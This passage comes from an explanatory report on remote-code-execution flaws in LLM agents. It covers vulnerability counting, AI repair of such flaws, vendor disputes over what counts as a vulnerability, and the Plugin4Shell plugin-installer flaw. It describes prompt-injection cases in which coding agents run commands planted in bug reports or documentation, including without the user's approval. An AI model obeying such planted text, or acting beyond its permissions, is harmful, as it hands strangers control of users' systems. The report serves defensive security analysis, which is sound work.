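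Unlike the other rows, the last two rows of the table show the make-up of published reports. If researchers stopped looking for flaws in login pages but kept looking for prompt injection, the share of reported flaws involving a model would rise even if no software had changed.

Bounties influence which flaws get reported. A platform such as Huntr pays for flaws in the projects it lists, so those projects get more attention than unlisted projects written just as carelessly. The number of identifiers can also overstate the number of flaws. JFrog points out that the flaw it found in Vanna.AI has two identifiers because another researcher, Tong Liu, had reported it independently through Huntr.

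Popularity on GitHub is also a poor guide to how people run an agent. The same version may run in an empty container at one company and beside a production database at another. Adversa AI's GuardFall survey counted an agent as exploitable if at least one documented configuration was exploitable, but users may not choose that configuration.

Estimating how common the flaw is would require a random sample of agents in use, with their actual settings, and one definition of a flaw. None of these studies attempted that. Their results are best read as minimum counts, because each team could find only the kinds of flaw it looked for. For example, VIPER-MCP has no test for code injection, the most common type in LiLCVE.

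### Repairing the flaws automatically

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI could repair the flaws in LiLCVE. They tried all 20 combinations of five repair agents and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). Each combination received a description of a flaw but no information about the fix. Two of the agents worked only on Python projects, so they attempted 35 of the 41 flaws.

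A patch counted as a success only if the program still built and passed every security and functional test. The security tests included variations on the original attack, so a patch that recognised only the published example would fail. The tests replayed fixed malicious output instead of querying a live model, because they were meant to check whether the repaired code could handle such output safely.

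On average, the combinations repaired 25.8 per cent of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, which was 10.8 percentage points lower than for LLM-ecosystem flaws and 15.5 points lower than for conventional software flaws. The average includes GPT-4o, a 2024 model that never repaired more than 15 per cent. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws (54 per cent) and 56 per cent of the ecosystem flaws. Better models may therefore close the gap, although OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Pro still repaired only 41 per cent of LLM-in-the-loop flaws, compared with 60 per cent of ecosystem flaws.

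The agents did best on parsing and dispatch flaws, though there were only three, and next best on flaws where the program ran generated code. Both categories probably had an obvious place to make the repair, such as a parser or an `eval` call. The agents did much worse on generated queries, tool actions and rendering. Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired no flaws in at least one of those three categories, though the rendering category contains only four flaws.

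It is less clear whether the model's involvement makes these flaws hard to repair. The developers' own fixes for them were larger, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for ecosystem flaws. The odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times those for ecosystem flaws, and adjusting for one other factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, made little difference. Adjusting for all of them together raised the ratio to 0.78, which suggests that other differences between the two groups explain part of the gap.

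Across all combinations, 571 attempts failed, often narrowly. In 219 (38 per cent), the patched program passed the functional tests but an attack still worked. In another 120 (21 per cent), the patch stopped the attacks but broke something that users needed.

One of those cases involved LlamaIndex, a framework that let a model write database queries. A malicious query could create files on the server. The repair agent's fix searched each query for dangerous keywords, which also blocked harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature that blocks the dangerous action however the query is worded.

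In the other published case, a chat interface called ChuanhuChatGPT displayed the model's output without removing harmful web code. The repair agent cleaned the output on one route to the screen but missed another. The developers fixed the flaw by cleaning all output at the final step before display. Both repair agents had tried to recognise bad text early, as the shell filters in MS-Agent and Hermes Agent did, while the developers put the control at the point where the text is used. A company that uses AI to repair its agents should therefore test each patch with new variations of the attack and with ordinary requests that look slightly suspicious.

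### Intended behaviour or a broken boundary

A vendor and a researcher can both describe an incident accurately, yet only the researcher may treat it as a security flaw. Suppose a coding agent reads a stranger's bug report and runs a harmful command from it through a general shell tool. The vendor can say that the tool worked as intended, because it exists to run whatever command the model requests, and that the user accepted the risk by turning off approval. The researcher can reply that the user asked for a bug fix and never allowed the stranger to run anything.

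Researchers also disagree about whether to count tools that are meant to run code, and that choice can add or remove a whole class of agents from a study's results. Sun and colleagues exclude any tool whose purpose is to run arbitrary commands, because calling it is "expected behavior rather than exploitation of an unintended data flow". The definition behind LLMSmith has no such exception, so it covers LangChain's agent for tables of data, whose tool is meant to run Python. ChainFuzzer's example of the downloaded patch also ends with a tool meant to run code.

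Vanna.AI responded to JFrog's report with a hardening guide, which didn't settle whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability. The guide leaves much of the work to the developers who build on Vanna. They control where the library runs and who can ask it questions, but the guide helps only those who read it. JFrog classed the flaw as remote code execution and published it with a CVE identifier, but an identifier doesn't necessarily mean that the vendor sees the problem the same way.

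Other vendors differ on when the flaw counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI tells developers to always sandbox its shell tool, which makes them responsible for deploying it safely. CrewAI initially pointed out that its documentation described the switch to a weaker sandbox, but later removed the whole tool. The Friendly Fire attack, which used a library's documentation, fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies. Microsoft treated the unsafe hotel search in Semantic Kernel as a vulnerability and fixed it.

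Vendors seem most willing to issue a fix when an attacker gets past a specific limit. For example, a hotel search should not run code, and an allowlist should block any program that isn't on it. When a vendor promises only that the product will run commands, an attacker has no comparable limit to get past.

The CWE and OWASP classifications reflect the same difference. The log counter that builds a shell string clearly falls under CWE-78, because it fails to neutralise special characters, and a developer can correct it in a few lines. A general shell tool has no characters to neutralise, so OWASP's Excessive Agency describes it better. The remedy there is to give the agent fewer permissions, which often depends on how each customer deploys it. Vulnerability databases list affected and fixed versions, which suits the log counter much better than the shell tool. An agent with no open entries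 in those databases could still execute strangers' commands.

There is a good practical argument for the vendors' position. If every successful prompt injection against a shell tool counted as a vulnerability in the agent, every such agent would have a vulnerability entry that no update could close. Users might then ignore the entries that an update would fix.

The argument that users accepted the risk is weak when a vendor encourages the risky use. AI companies advertise agents for reviewing untrusted code, and some leave the sandbox off by default. A user who follows the advertised workflow has not made an informed decision to let the code's author run programs.

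Whether an outsider got past a limit that the product offered is a more useful test of a vulnerability than the tool's purpose. If an agent is supposed to ask before running risky commands and a stranger's text makes it run one without asking, that is a vulnerability, even though the shell worked as designed. The attacks that Trail of Bits reported in 2025 were of this kind. If the user has turned off every limit, the result may not be a defect that a patch can fix, but it is still RCE by proxy, and the operator needs to deal with it.

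### Plugin4Shell: code that runs without the model choosing it

Some flaws in agents allow remote code execution without the model doing anything. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, describes one that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four can install plugins, which are add-ons that users find through a marketplace. To stop a plugin's owner from changing the code after a review, the marketplace records an identifier for the exact version reviewed.

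According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the recorded version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the installer accept different code and still report the approved version. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything when the malicious version arrives. The attacker must control a plugin's repository, so this attack is harder for a stranger to carry out than one through a bug report or a web page.

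The fix is for the agent to compare the plugin version it fetched with the approved one and stop if they differ. AIR says that no marketplace can correct the problem, so users have to update the agent itself. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. When Constantin's article appeared on 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot.

A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented Plugin4Shell, because the installer is ordinary code and the model doesn't choose what it fetches. Under the definitions in LiLCVE, Plugin4Shell is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability, and it fits OWASP's Supply Chain category. There is also little room to dispute whether the behaviour was intended, since the recorded version exists to prevent such a substitution. A survey that counted it as RCE by proxy would make steering the model look more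 common than the evidence shows.

Google declined to fix Gemini CLI for a different reason: it is retiring the program. Business customers who still have access would probably be safest if they stopped using plugins or moved to another agent.
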